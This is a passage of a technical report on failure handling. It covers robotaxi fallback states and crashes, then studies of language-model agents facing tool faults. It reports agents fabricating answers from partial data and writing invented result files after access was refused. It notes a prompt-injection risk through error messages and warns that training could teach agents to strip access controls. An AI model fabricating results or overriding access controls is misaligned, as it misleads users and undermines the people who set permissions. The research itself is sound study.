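Cruise, a robotaxi company owned mostly by General Motors, sorted faults into five degraded states according to how much driving ability the car had left. The list appears in a root-cause analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent, which Cruise (2024) filed with the California Public Utilities Commission after a serious crash:

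| State | Fault | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Harmless, but needs servicing | Carry on until the end of the shift |
| 2 | Tolerable fault in a safety system | Finish the trip, under stricter limits if necessary, and return to the depot |
| 3 | Fault that puts the ability to drive at risk | Pull over to a safe place at the roadside, park and switch on the hazard lights |
| 4 | Partial loss of the main driving system | Slow down gradually on the back-up system, steering clear of places such as junctions |
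| 5 | Total loss of the main driving system | Brake quickly to a stop in the lane |

The list has no separate entry for motorways, where even the hard shoulder is a dangerous place to wait. A car in state 2 could leave at the next exit, but a car in state 5 would have to stop among fast traffic. From state 3 onwards, a car stays where it stopped until a field team collects it.

Aurora's *Capability spotlight* (2022) describes how the company, which develops driverless lorries, tests such responses. In June 2022, it began injecting faults on public highways in Texas. In one test, one of the two crew members cut off the data from the front centre lidar. The fault management system detected that data was missing, traced the loss to that sensor and rated it as a possible critical safety risk. The lorry switched on its hazard lights, slowed down, searched for a wide enough shoulder and stopped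 there. For other faults, the lorry may continue at a lower speed.

Aurora reported running dozens of these tests a day, but did not report how often the system missed a fault, raised a false alarm or failed to pull over properly. As with MoME, a sensor that sends nothing is easier to detect than one that sends false data. The lorry couldn't yet leave its degraded mode, so a crew member had to drive it back into traffic.

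Aurora does not say which parts of its system use machine learning. It describes the injected faults as tests rather than training, although it expects further training to teach the lorry to rejoin the road. Cruise used a deep-learning model to predict how other road users would move, but engineers set the thresholds and severity levels that determined the car's response to a collision. They also defined its five degraded states, whereas Kyon, the walking robot, found its own gait for each dead motor.

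### Cruise: a frontal collision classified as a side impact

On the evening of 2 October 2023, a woman was crossing a street in San Francisco against the signal when a human driver in a Nissan hit her. The impact threw her into the path of an empty Cruise robotaxi in the next lane, which braked a quarter of a second before it hit her too. Exponent and Koopman give the following times, counted from the robotaxi's impact:

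| Time in seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The front bumper hits the woman at 30 km/h |
| 0.23 | The left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 | The car comes to a stop |
| 1.83 | The car starts to pull over, dragging her along |
| 3.8 | The traction control reacts to a spinning wheel |
| Within 5 | Remote assistants connect to the car's video and sound |
| 5.8 | A mismatch between the wheels' rotation triggers a degraded state |
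| 8.8 | The car stops for good, about 6 metres further on |

After a collision, Cruise's software either kept the car where it was or made it pull over, depending on what the car had hit, which part of the car was hit and how severe the impact was. To locate the impact, the software used the objects it had been tracking just before the collision. The woman was lying on the road, and the lidars could detect only one raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane. The tracking data therefore placed her beside the car, and the software classified the collision as a side impact.

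Because the software mistook the collision for a side impact, it tried to stop in the outermost lane instead of making the emergency stop it would have made for a frontal impact. The car was already in that lane, but its map labelled the lane's edge wrongly, so the software did not register the position as valid and drove on. Exponent names the misclassified impact as the root cause and the map error as a contributing factor. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), submitted to the federal road safety regulator, gives the same main explanation.

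The engineers gave the software a cautious default for what the car had hit, but not for where on the car the impact occurred. The software treated anything that was not a motor vehicle or other large object as a pedestrian, so it made no difference that it had stopped tracking the woman as a person. A rule that treated a collision as frontal unless the tracking data clearly showed otherwise might have kept the car still.

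The car stopped dragging the woman because her body held back a wheel, and the software entered a degraded state when the wheels were no longer turning together. It had recognised that something was wrong with the car's movement but not that a person was underneath. Without this response, the car might have gone on for up to 30 metres. The delivery robot's catch-all rule for abnormal readings would work in the same way.

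Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the crash. But the map error was a fault if the term includes defects in something the system depends on. Koopman prefers the term "functional insufficiency" for cases where a system works as built but is inadequate for the situation.

Cruise recalled the software in 950 cars and said that a car running the updated version would have stayed where it was on 2 October. It estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. Its cars had driven just over five million miles. The chance of at least one such collision in that distance is about 39 per cent at the higher rate and 5 per cent at the lower rate, so the lower rate looks doubtful.

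Koopman wants to change the fallback as well as the diagnosis. He argues that after a collision a car should wait briefly for help from remote assistants, because the possible situations are too varied for software to assess alone. In this case the car waited only a twentieth of a second before moving again, although remote assistants connected within five seconds of the impact. One of them later reported seeing the woman flung onto the bonnet and hearing the bumps. Waiting would also protect people from wrong diagnoses that nobody has anticipated, whereas the recall dealt with a pedestrian lying low in front of the car.

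A car that stops and waits blocks the lane. Koopman suggests that Cruise may have designed its cars to clear the road quickly because robotaxis had been criticised for blocking traffic. He also advises readers to assume that the investigation reports, which Cruise commissioned, show the company in the best possible light. Even so, Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

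California suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October, accusing the company of not disclosing the dragging. Cruise paused its whole driverless fleet two days later and eventually gave up the business.

### Waymo: cars waiting for an answer

Waiting for a remote assistant works only if one is free. On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco, where Waymo runs a large robotaxi service. Waymo's cars can recognise a dark traffic light and treat the junction as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the fleet crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

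Sometimes, however, a car requested confirmation from a remote assistant before going, and waited for the answer. According to a timeline that Waymo (2026) later gave the California regulator, the first lights failed around noon, and the cars had no notable problems for several hours. At about 5 pm, requests rose far above normal. Answers took longer, and some cars waited at dark junctions. Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55 pm and instructed the cars to park or return to their depots.

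Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent time in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes that counted under the regulator's rules as needing outside help. In more than 96 per cent of these, the car drove on by itself, and in the rest, fewer than 64, people had to retrieve it. Waymo knows of two cars that emergency workers moved. It also points out that the total includes stops with other causes, such as heavy traffic, so the number of long waits for confirmation is unknown.

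A simple model with invented numbers can explain how cars that had coped for hours could suddenly get stuck. Suppose there are 800 cars, and each sends a question to an assistant after every 15 minutes of driving. Twenty assistants, each taking half a minute per answer, can answer 40 questions a minute. If all 800 cars were moving, they would send about 53 a minute. A queue therefore builds up until only 600 cars are moving, because 600 cars send 40 questions a minute. The other 200 wait at junctions, each for about five minutes.

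If the company doubled this fleet to 1,600 without hiring more assistants, there would still be only 600 cars moving, and the other 1,000 would each be waiting about 25 minutes for an answer. But if the original 800 cars asked half as many questions, the assistants would receive about 27 a minute and could answer nearly all of them immediately.

Waymo's main change is meant to reduce the number of confirmation requests from its cars. Staff can now mark a region as blacked out, and with this information the cars can cross dark junctions with fewer requests. A sudden rise in requests also triggers an alert so that the company can react sooner. Waymo said it introduced the confirmations as a precaution when its service was young and was now adapting them to the size of its fleet.

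Critics wanted more than this. Missy Cummings, a robotics professor at George Mason University and former adviser to the US road safety regulator, told reporters that the federal government should regulate remote operations and make sure companies have back-up for catastrophic failures. In the same report, carried by the Cyprus Mail, Koopman called on regulators to demand proof that robotaxis could handle an earthquake. Both think companies should need additional permits once their fleets exceed a certain size. Waymo told the California regulator that the outage raised no safety or reliability issues that new rules should address.

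Waymo's changes should help in another power cut, but an earthquake could also block roads and knock out the mobile network, leaving cars unable to contact anyone for help. The December power cut had already affected Waymo's own facilities, so the company had begun calling cars back at about 3 pm.

Koopman's advice to wait for help after a collision is compatible with his criticism of Waymo, whose cars waited for help. Collisions are rare and mostly unrelated to each other, so a small team can respond to each within seconds, but a power cut makes hundreds of cars need help within the same hour.

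### Wuhan: at least 100 cars stopped in the road

At 8:57 pm on 31 March 2026, people in Wuhan, China, began to report that robotaxis were blocking the roads, according to Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). The cars belonged to Apollo Go, the internet company Baidu's robotaxi service. TechNode's *Apollo Go robotaxi glitch in China’s Wuhan triggers major traffic delays* (2026) describes them stopped on main roads and elevated expressways, some in the fast lane, with their hazard lights flashing. A traffic police officer said 100 or more cars had stopped.

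Nobody was injured. The doors could open, but some passengers were afraid to get out into heavy traffic and called the police, according to The Star's *Robotaxi outage caused by 'system failure'* (2026). An Associated Press report in The Republic describes a passenger whose screen displayed a message that there was a malfunction and that staff would arrive within five minutes. When nobody came, the passenger pressed the SOS button, was told that help was on its way, and eventually got out alone.

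The police blamed a "system malfunction" without elaborating, and the investigation was still open when these reports appeared. In *China's Autonomous Driving Permit Suspension*, an article for investors, Miller (2026) attributes the stoppage to a failure of Baidu's cloud system, though the initial police statement does not confirm this. Miller also reports that China stopped issuing new permits for automated driving on 29 April.

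Whatever the cause, the cars responded much as Cruise's list prescribes for state 5. For a single car, stopping in the lane with hazard lights on can be a reasonable last resort, because other drivers can go round it until a crew collects it. Suppose 1,000 robotaxis each break down once in 1,000 hours of driving, independently of each other, and a crew needs half an hour to clear one away. The fleet will average one breakdown an hour, and about half the time no car will be blocking the road.

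If 100 of these cars stop at once and ten crews are available, clearing them all will take five hours. A promise of help within five minutes may be realistic for one breakdown, but it is impossible to keep for most passengers in this case. Drivers who would normally go round one stopped car may also find several in a row.

The danger to other drivers is greatest on fast roads at night. Exponent cites research in which drivers took two to three seconds to react to unexpected hazards in the dark. At 80 km/h, a driver who reacts in that time and brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs 94 to 116 metres to stop. Hazard lights make a stationary car easier to see, but on a curved expressway they may not be visible from that distance.

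Aurora's tests would not reveal this kind of problem, because they inject a fault into one lorry while the rest of the fleet is healthy. To find it, a developer would have to simulate a whole fleet and disable something all the vehicles share, such as a map server or a remote centre. The developer could then change the fallback so that each car can reach the roadside using only its onboard software. Installing software updates on a tenth of the fleet at a time would limit how many cars stop together if an update is faulty.

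Wuhan had the largest of these blockages, but Engadget's *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride* (2026) lists others in San Antonio, Los Angeles and Atlanta. It also cites reports that software shutdowns sometimes made Amazon's Zoox robotaxis stop abruptly. Sudden braking, often for debris that wasn't there, was the most common cause of injury among people who test automated cars. Making a car stop more readily can therefore hurt people even when no other vehicle is nearby.

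### Federal standards in the United States

The United States has no federal performance standard for how an automated car must behave in normal driving or during a fallback. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, has begun work on one. On 30 July 2026, it announced a three-year, $5 million consortium with an SAE affiliate to collect the necessary data (Hunton, *NHTSA Takes Major Steps in Establishing an Autonomous Vehicle Framework*, 2026).

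In *US aims to set guardrails for autonomous vehicle behavior*, NHTSA head Jonathan Morrison told Stillman in an interview that the agency wants to define "behavioral competencies" and tests that show a manufacturer whether its vehicle meets them. The agency hopes to finish before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. The consortium's three years, counted from the announcement, would end about six months later.

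Until then, NHTSA relies mainly on recalls and enforcement, which usually begin after something has gone wrong. In June 2026, it withdrew its proposal for AV STEP, a voluntary programme for evaluating automated vehicles. On the same day, it proposed to let cars without manual controls omit the brake pedal, but they would still have to meet existing limits on stopping distance, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). These limits do not cover when or where a car should stop.

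Other plans address the problems in San Francisco more directly. Mondaq's *Green Lights And Red Flags* (2026) reports that NHTSA is updating its guidance for the first time since 2017 and has invited comments on remote assistance and on what cars should do after a crash. The agency had written to developers on 8 July about a "clear pattern" of driverless cars getting in the way of emergency services. A bill in Congress would require emergency hotlines and enforceable performance standards. In the autumn, NHTSA proposed new lighting rules for automated vehicles and scheduled a workshop for 1 and 2 December on regulating such vehicles, according to The Legal 500's *NHTSA Closes Out 2026 With Major AV, Tire And Recall Initiatives* (2026).

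An opinion article in Streetsblog USA argues that the new standards should test what a car does when its confidence drops and define what remote assistants may authorise. Such a test might have exposed the flaw in Cruise's collision response if it had included a person lying in front of the car. It would also have to cover more than one vehicle, because a Waymo car on its own could pass a test with a single dark traffic light and an assistant ready to answer, and an Apollo Go car on its own could pass by stopping with its hazard lights on.

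## What language model agents do when a tool fails

A language model agent is a language model connected to software tools, which it can use to search files, query a database or book a flight. To use a tool, the model writes the tool's name and its inputs, such as a file name. The surrounding program runs the tool and adds the result to the conversation as text, which is the model's only information about what the tool did. After reading the updated conversation, the model writes either another tool call or its final answer.

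A tool can fail in several ways:

- Explicit error: the tool rejects the call, for instance because a developer has renamed one of its inputs.
- Timeout: no result arrives within the time limit, although the action may still have gone through.
- Denial: the agent lacks permission to open a file or use a service.
- Partial data: the tool returns some of the records, with no sign that others are missing.
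- Plausible wrong value: the result has the right format but the wrong content, such as an outdated price.

Errors, timeouts and denials give the model a message, but partial data and wrong values look like normal results. *Outcome Monitors* (Panthi and Abdelfattah, 2026) cites a case from a working system in which a tool returned a stored copy of a web error page. The agent treated the page as the requested content and produced a confident, made-up analysis. In that system, people reading the output were the first to catch 70 per cent of the faults that came without a message.

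### What an agent can fall back to

When a tool fails, an agent's main options are to retry the call, use another tool, give a partial answer and mark it as partial, or stop and report the problem. A successful retry returns the agent to its nominal mode, much as reloading the parameters does for an image classifier. Another tool may give the full result, perhaps more slowly. The last two options are degraded modes in the strict sense, because the agent delivers less without telling the user anything false.

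Cruise's engineers wrote down which faults put a robotaxi into which state. Agents often have no such list, and the model chooses a response from what it reads in the conversation. Even a simple retry can be the wrong choice. Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026), in *Same Error, Different Recovery*, warn that a timeout doesn't prove that an action failed, so an agent that repeats a payment may pay twice. They advise restricting retries to calls that only read data or are otherwise safe to repeat.

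### Faults with and without an error message

In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) measured how often agents notice a fault. He used 24 tasks from an existing test collection, in which agents work with simulated services such as file systems, travel booking and share trading. The six models were Claude Haiku 4.5 with and without extended reasoning, DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3 and two versions of Qwen3. Unlike the developers of the agent PALADIN, he did not train the models on tool failures before testing them.

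Each trial contained at most one fault. The faults with an error message were a timeout, a missing tool and a renamed input. In the fault without an error message, the program changed a number by 20 to 60 per cent, dropped an item from a list or replaced a field. After the fault, the tools usually worked normally again, so the agent could still finish the task.

A separate language model then read the tool's result and the agent's next words, and judged whether the agent had treated the result as a problem. It didn't know whether the trial contained a fault. On 92 trials that Kraishan also judged by hand, the two agreed 86 per cent of the time. Out of 1,920 trials, he excluded 226 in which the planned fault never occurred. The main results were:

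| What the tool returned | Trials | Agent treated it as a problem | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| An explicit error, including timeouts | 936 | 91.3% | 88–94% |
| A plausible wrong value | 374 | 58.8% | 46–71% |
| A correct result | 306 | 26.8% | 18–37% |

The last row is needed to interpret the other two, because an agent that complained about every result would score 100 per cent on both kinds of fault without recognising either. These agents appeared to see a problem in about a quarter of correct results, so some of their complaints about wrong values must also have been unrelated to the fault.

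A rough correction is possible if such unrelated complaints are equally common in all trials. The share p of wrong values that the agents really noticed then satisfies

p + (1 − p) · 0.268 = 0.588

which gives p = 0.44. The same calculation for explicit errors gives 0.88. By this estimate, the agents recognised nearly nine in ten explicit errors but fewer than half of the wrong values. And since most tool results in normal use are correct, most complaints would be false alarms, as with the supervisors of image classifiers.

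Agents detected the three faults with an error message at almost the same rate, between 91.2 and 91.6 per cent, although these faults call for different responses. Kraishan concludes that agents respond to the error message and pay much less attention to the content of a result.

Some of the wrong values may have been impossible to recognise. A fuel level above the tank's capacity is plainly wrong, but a share price that is 20 per cent too high looks like any other share price. *SSCBench* (2026) points out that two runs can have the same fault and the same outcome even though only one agent saw evidence against the wrong value. Missing a fault therefore reflects worse on an agent that had such evidence.

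Kraishan also measured recovery by comparing the final state of the simulated services with that of a fault-free run of the same model. Two fault-free runs ended in the same state 63.3 per cent of the time. The figure fell to 39.9 per cent when a tool was missing. It was about 60 per cent for each of the other faults, including wrong values, and that difference is within the normal variation.

The wrong values could still have caused harm. If an agent reads a false share price and passes it on to the user, the run can count as recovered because the trading account doesn't change.

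### How partial data becomes a false answer

Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, graded agents' answers. The agents worked with real files, small databases and a local web server on 30 tasks with known answers. The researchers tested nine types of fault on four models and collected 2,100 runs with a planned fault.

In one run, the agent had to add up the revenue in a set of records. The tool returned only half of the rows and no error message. The agent added these rows and reported "total revenue across all rows: 32000.00". The correct total was $48,750, so the answer was about a third too low.

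Checking the arithmetic or searching for invented numbers would not have exposed the mistake, because the figures came from the tool and the sum of the returned rows was right. If the rows came from a file, the agent could have counted the file's lines with another command and compared that count with the number of rows it had received. It could then have read the file another way, or reported that the available rows came to $32,000 and that others were missing.

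Kaynar and colleagues call such an answer a fabrication, meaning a wrong or unsupported value that the agent presents as fact. An "honest failure" is a run in which the agent reports that the data is unavailable or gives no result. The outcomes varied widely between models:

| Model | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 67.6% | 5.5% | 26.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 33.0% | 18.7% | 48.4% |
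| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 62.9% | 19.0% | 18.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.9% | 25.9% | 55.2% |

Claude Haiku 4.5 recovered almost as often as DeepSeek-V4 but fabricated more than three times as often. The success rates alone do not show this difference.

The outcomes also depended on the fault:

| Fault | Effect of a retry | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | Partial again | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
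| Malformed output | Same corruption | 55.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| Permission denied | Fails again | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |
| Timeout | Works half the time | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% |
| Network error | Works half the time | 58.3% | 13.9% | 27.8% |
| Login required | Fails again | 33.3% | 13.2% | 53.4% |
| Command ends with an error | Fails again | 55.6% | 11.1% | 33.3% |
| Not found | Fails again | 58.6% | 11.1% | 30.3% |
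| Locked database | Works half the time | 55.3% | 6.1% | 38.6% |

The figure for partial data is probably too low, because in 84 of the 307 runs with this fault, the fault changed nothing, for instance because the result had only one row to begin with.

Kaynar and colleagues conclude that the type of fault matters more than the model, because it explains 1.6 times as much of the variation in fabrication in their analysis. But both explain little of it, about 6 per cent for the fault and 4 per cent for the model, and the result depends heavily on one type of fault, partial data. Across the other eight faults, fabrication ranges only from 6 to 16 per cent, which is less than the spread between the four models.

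A further experiment gives better evidence that the content of a result causes fabrication. The researchers kept the task, the tool and the moment of the fault the same, and changed only what the tool returned. Agents fabricated in 35.2 per cent of runs after misleading partial data, in about 20 per cent after an empty result and in 16 per cent after a denial. DeepSeek-V4 fabricated in 25 per cent of runs after partial data and in none after a denial. Llama-3.1-8B's rate was high in both cases, at 37 and 33 per cent.

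Agents that repeated a visibly failing call three or more times fabricated in 7 per cent of runs, compared with 20.7 per cent for those that repeated it at most once. This suggests that most fabrication begins when an agent accepts a bad result the first time it sees it. It doesn't show that retrying reduces fabrication, because the second group includes every run with partial data, a fault that never produces a visible failure, and those runs raise the group's average.

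### Checking results and answers

Kaynar and colleagues added a checking component, the Monitor. After an error appears, a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, reviews each step and can send the agent advice. When the agent submits its final answer, ordinary code looks for the answer's figures in the tool results and recalculates totals from the rows the agent retrieved. A language model then checks only whether the answer addresses the original question. If a check fails, the agent may revise its answer once.

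With the Monitor, correct recovery rose from 45.6 to 56.3 per cent and fabrication fell from 17.3 to 10.8 per cent. An earlier version, which only asked a language model whether an answer was made up, rejected correct answers almost as often as wrong ones. The improved version makes about six extra model calls in a run where the agent takes 11 steps. For Claude Haiku 4.5, it cut fabrication by 6.9 percentage points but also reduced correct recovery by 5.7.

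The Monitor helped least with partial data, where fabrication fell only from 38.3 to 32.1 per cent. Its first stage responds to error messages, which partial data does not trigger, and its second stage compares the answer with the same incomplete rows that misled the agent. A self-check on the delivery robot's frozen camera fails for the same reason.

Kaynar and colleagues also removed the written reasoning that agents normally produce before each action. The agents recovered correctly as often as before, but their fabrication rate rose from 17.3 to 25.6 per cent, and from 38 to 52 per cent when a tool returned partial data. Writing out a thought such as "this result looks incomplete" seems to give the agent a chance to reject bad data.

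Kraishan's results appear to contradict those of Kaynar and colleagues. In his three pairs of related models, the versions with more reasoning treated faults as a problem 9.3 points less often and recovered no more often. But Kaynar and colleagues changed how the same models worked, while Kraishan mostly compared different models. He also counted a fault as noticed only if the agent wrote about it, so a reasoning model that noticed a fault and worked around it without saying so would be counted as missing it.

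Panthi and Abdelfattah check each tool result before the agent can act on it. Their program learns simple rules from 400 fault-free runs, for instance that a price is always positive. When a result breaks a rule, the program adds a notice that describes the problem and lists tools the agent could use next. In one evaluation, it flagged 79.6 per cent of the faults that came without an error message and raised false alarms on 1.4 per cent of normal results.

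On 80 tasks with such faults, the notices raised the completion rate across four models from 10.9 to 28.1 per cent. The gain disappeared when the researchers removed the list of tools from the notice, which suggests that knowing about a fault did little to help these agents unless they were also given a fallback. A general caution with the list worked as well as a precise diagnosis.

Panthi and Abdelfattah also tested their rules on faults based on a published list of real incidents, and detection fell to 46 per cent for faults outside the rules' vocabulary. Missing rows would be hard to catch with such rules unless the result also included something to check them against, such as a row count.

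### The same error in a different place

Woo and colleagues kept the error text the same and varied how it reached the model. They used invented tasks with three kinds of error, each with its own correct response. After a temporary error, the model should repeat the call. If the error message specifies an input to change, the model should correct it and call again. If the model can't fix the problem, it should stop and tell the user.

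Agent programs normally put the error in a tool message, the part of the conversation reserved for tool results. With the error there, five of the six models in the first experiment repeated the call after a temporary error in at most 37 per cent of cases, and Qwen3-8B never did. Adding a sentence to the tool message saying that a retry should work raised Qwen3-8B's retry rate only to 8 per cent. When the researchers instead deleted the failed call and put the error and the same sentence at the end of the user's request, the rate was 100 per cent.

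This second form had a serious flaw. In a later experiment, Llama-3.3-70B correctly stopped after 95 per cent of the errors it couldn't fix when it received them in the normal way, but after only 2 per cent when the researchers deleted the failed call. When they kept the failed call and added the note afterwards as a new user message, it stopped every time.

Even with the stronger instruction "Do not call any tool again", the smaller Llama-3.1-8B called a tool in all 60 cases when the failed call was deleted from the conversation. Adding a new user message after the failed call made it stop in 59 of 60. A message's position in the conversation can therefore matter more than its wording, although the best position differed between models. Because the added sentence told the models what to do, these experiments measure how well they follow advice about a fault rather than their ability to diagnose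 it.

The researchers then built a program layer that recognises error messages and adds the note automatically. They tested it with a coding agent that had to fetch data from a service, write a result file and run tests. In 12 runs, the service refused access. With the layer, the agent reported the refusal every time and wrote no file. Without it, the agent wrote a result file in five of the 12 runs, and it must have made up the contents because it never received any data.

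The layer is weakest at diagnosing errors. On a benchmark with unfamiliar error messages, its rules gave the right advice for only 30 per cent of the errors, the wrong advice for 4 per cent, and none for the rest. The layer still raised the success rate by 14.2 points for smaller models and 10.5 for larger ones, but it made no measurable difference on Kraishan's tasks. The layer also creates a security risk. It puts text from a tool into a message that the model may treat as coming from the user, so an attacker could hide instructions in an error message.

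### Newer models and explicit warnings

The three main studies tested models weaker than the strongest available in autumn 2026. Llama-3.1 dates from 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 from 2025, though DeepSeek-V4 was more recent. Woo and colleagues tested 13 open models with 3 to 70 billion parameters, all small enough for researchers to run themselves. Kaynar and colleagues used a leading model, Claude Opus 5.5, only to grade the answers.

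Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Fail*, tested stronger models, including GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, though these too now have successors. Their benchmark, ToolMaze, has 400 tasks with simulated tools. Woo and colleagues also used it, as did Panthi and Abdelfattah. Some faults produce an error message and others return wrong data. The researchers designed the wrong data to be recognisable by common sense alone, for instance a negative price or a record last updated before it was created.

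Without faults, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 77 per cent of the tasks and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview 71 per cent. The table shows their success rates with faults, first with a standard prompt (the instructions an agent receives before it starts) and then with one that warns of tool failures:

| Fault | Claude, standard | Claude, warned | Gemini, standard | Gemini, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary error | 49.0% | 75.5% | 59.8% | 65.3% |
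| Permanent error | 27.0% | 39.5% | 30.0% | 42.5% |
| Wrong data on the first call only | 5.8% | 27.8% | 6.8% | 43.3% |
| Wrong data on every call | 6.0% | 25.3% | 9.0% | 34.0% |

With the standard prompt, both models failed on more than 90 per cent of the tasks with visibly wrong data. Undetectable faults therefore can't be the only reason for low detection in other tests.

The warning helped these two models a great deal, but shorter instructions had little effect in other studies. Kraishan asked two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 to check briefly whether each result was what they expected, and detection didn't change. Kaynar and colleagues told agents never to make up a value. Fabrication fell from 17.3 to 13.7 per cent overall, but it didn't fall when the data was partial. An agent that believes its data is complete has no reason to apply the instruction.

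Zhu and colleagues used a more specific warning, which told the agent to check that fields were present and values were reasonable, and explained when to stop. The models were also stronger and the faults easier to notice, so the results don't show which difference mattered most. Zhu and colleagues used the warning only in tasks with a fault, so it is unclear how often a warned agent would reject good data.

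Increasing model size may not be enough to make agents recover well from tool faults. Among six open models, a tenfold increase in size was associated with a gain of 17.9 points on tasks without faults, but only 4.9 points in recovery from faults. The estimate is rough because the models are few, come from different companies and differ in more than size.

### Which fallbacks count as success

The benchmarks do not agree on what an agent should do after a fault:

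| Study | Retry | Another tool | Partial answer, marked as such | Stop and report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kraishan | Success if the final state matches a fault-free run | Same rule | Same rule, so usually a failure | Same rule, so usually a failure |
| Kaynar and colleagues | Success if the answer is correct | Success if the answer is correct | No category of its own | Counted separately as honest failure |
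| Woo and colleagues, invented tasks | Success after a temporary error, or with a corrected input | Not a success | Not tested | Success if the agent can't fix the error |
| Zhu and colleagues | Success if the fault is temporary | Success | Not on the list of successes | Success if no other route exists |

None of them specifically rewards a partial answer that the agent labels as partial, although this could have been the most useful response to the half-empty revenue data. The warning prompt from Zhu and colleagues even tells agents to stop rather than continue with incomplete results. That is sensible for a payment, but a user who needs a rough revenue figure may prefer half the data, clearly labelled, to no answer.

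The honest failure category also includes runs in which the agent gave no answer, for example because it used up its 20 steps. The agent misleads nobody in these runs, but it may not have recognised the fault or chosen to stop.

Kaynar and colleagues also tested letting the agent repair the fault itself. They had normally prevented agents from changing a locked file's permissions. When they allowed it, DeepSeek-V4's rate of correct answers after a denial rose from 9.7 to 81.9 per cent. In these tasks, the lock was an injected fault, so removing it was right, but on a company's computers somebody may have locked the file on purpose, and the error message would look the same. Training an agent to maximise this score could teach it to remove access controls whenever they blocked a task.

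## PALADIN, an agent trained on tool failures

Developers often teach a language model to use tools by having it imitate successful runs. They record an agent completing a task, then train the model to write what the agent wrote at each step. If the tools always worked in these recordings, the model gets no examples of what to write after an error message.

Zhou, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRobustBench*, found that training on examples without faults can even make recovery worse. They compared Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, with a version fine-tuned on 4,000 such examples. In each recovery test, the model's first tool call returned an error, and the model succeeded if it then made a correct call. The original model succeeded in about 37 per cent of cases and the fine-tuned one in about 2 per cent, although the two did almost equally well when the tools worked.

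Training an agent on examples of recovery seems to help more than training it on additional successful runs. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) fine-tuned an agent for desktop applications, using 8,577 runs that recover from a mistake. Training the same model on an equal amount of text from successful runs of the same tasks brought much smaller gains.

In September 2025, Vuddanti, Chittiprolu and colleagues applied this idea to faulty tools in *PALADIN*. They wrote over 50,000 training examples, most of which contain a fault and a recovery.

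### How the training examples are made

The tasks come from ToolBench, a large collection of tasks that agents solve with web services. GPT-5 plays the part of the tools, so no real service has to fail. The examples take shape in four steps:

1. A program injects a chosen fault at a chosen step, for instance a timeout at the second tool call.
2. It finds the first error in the run and deletes everything after it.
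3. GPT-5 receives the task, the tool descriptions, the conversation so far and the error, and writes the rest of the run. It may retry, correct the input, switch to another tool, or end by explaining the failure.
4. The program stores the run with labels for the type of fault, the step and the outcome. The tag "Recovery:" marks each corrective step.

GPT-5 produced these recoveries, which Vuddanti and colleagues call expert demonstrations. It worked from a dictionary of more than 55 failures and remedies, which the researchers compiled from developer forums, software documentation, engineering blogs and academic studies. After a server error, for example, the agent should retry after increasingly long waits, and report the problem if three or four attempts fail. After a "not found" error, it should check the address and then try another tool. So people chose PALADIN's fallbacks, as Cruise's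 engineers did for its robotaxis, and GPT-5 adapted them to each task.

About a fifth of the examples contain no fault, so the model also practises ordinary tool use. A variant trained on the injected failures without the written recoveries tended to retry once and rarely changed its plan or switched tools.

In the example printed in the paper, a user is researching social media influencers, and the agent looks up Nike's Instagram profile. The tool returns the profile with an empty error field, yet the agent's next step, fetching Nike's recent posts, carries the tag "Recovery:". The printed tool result is abridged, but it shows no fault to recover from. If many examples were like this, the model would learn to raise false alarms by announcing a recovery after a normal result.

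### Fine-tuning and the look-up

Training minimises

L = L_SFT + λ · L_rec

L_SFT is the usual penalty for giving a low probability to the words in the training runs. L_rec applies the same penalty only to the words after a "Recovery:" tag. These words therefore count for more, and λ sets how much more.

The researchers did not retrain all of the model's weights. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves each original weight matrix W as it is and adds the product of two thin matrices:

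W′ = W + (α/r) · B · A

Here B has r columns and A has r rows, and training changes only these two matrices. Vuddanti and colleagues set r to 16 and α to 32. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million numbers, while B and A together contain about 131,000, less than 1 per cent as many. Training so few numbers takes fewer computing resources and is meant to preserve the model's existing skills. But the product of B and A is applied to every input, including tasks in which nothing goes wrong.

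PALADIN supplements its training with a bank of more than 55 example failures. When an error appears at run time, it picks the most similar example and carries out the remedy stored with it.

A fault without an error message, such as partial data, can't trigger this look-up unless the model first notices it.

### Recovery rates

Vuddanti and colleagues use four measures:

- Recovery rate: the share of failures from which the agent recovered.
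- Task success rate: the share of tasks that it completed.
- Catastrophic success rate: the share of failures after which it did not falsely claim success. Despite the name, a high value is good.
- Efficiency score: 1 divided by the average number of steps per task.

In its abstract, PALADIN reports a recovery rate of 89.86 per cent for the trained agent and 23.75 per cent for the untrained one, and calls this a "+66% relative improvement". The rate rose by 66 percentage points, which is a relative increase of 278 per cent. The results table has 89.68 instead of 89.86, so two digits were probably swapped.

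These figures are for Gemma-3-12B, one of four models in the study. The table gives the recovery rates on PaladinEval, the researchers' own benchmark:

| Agent | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen-2.5-14B | AM-Thinking V1 | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
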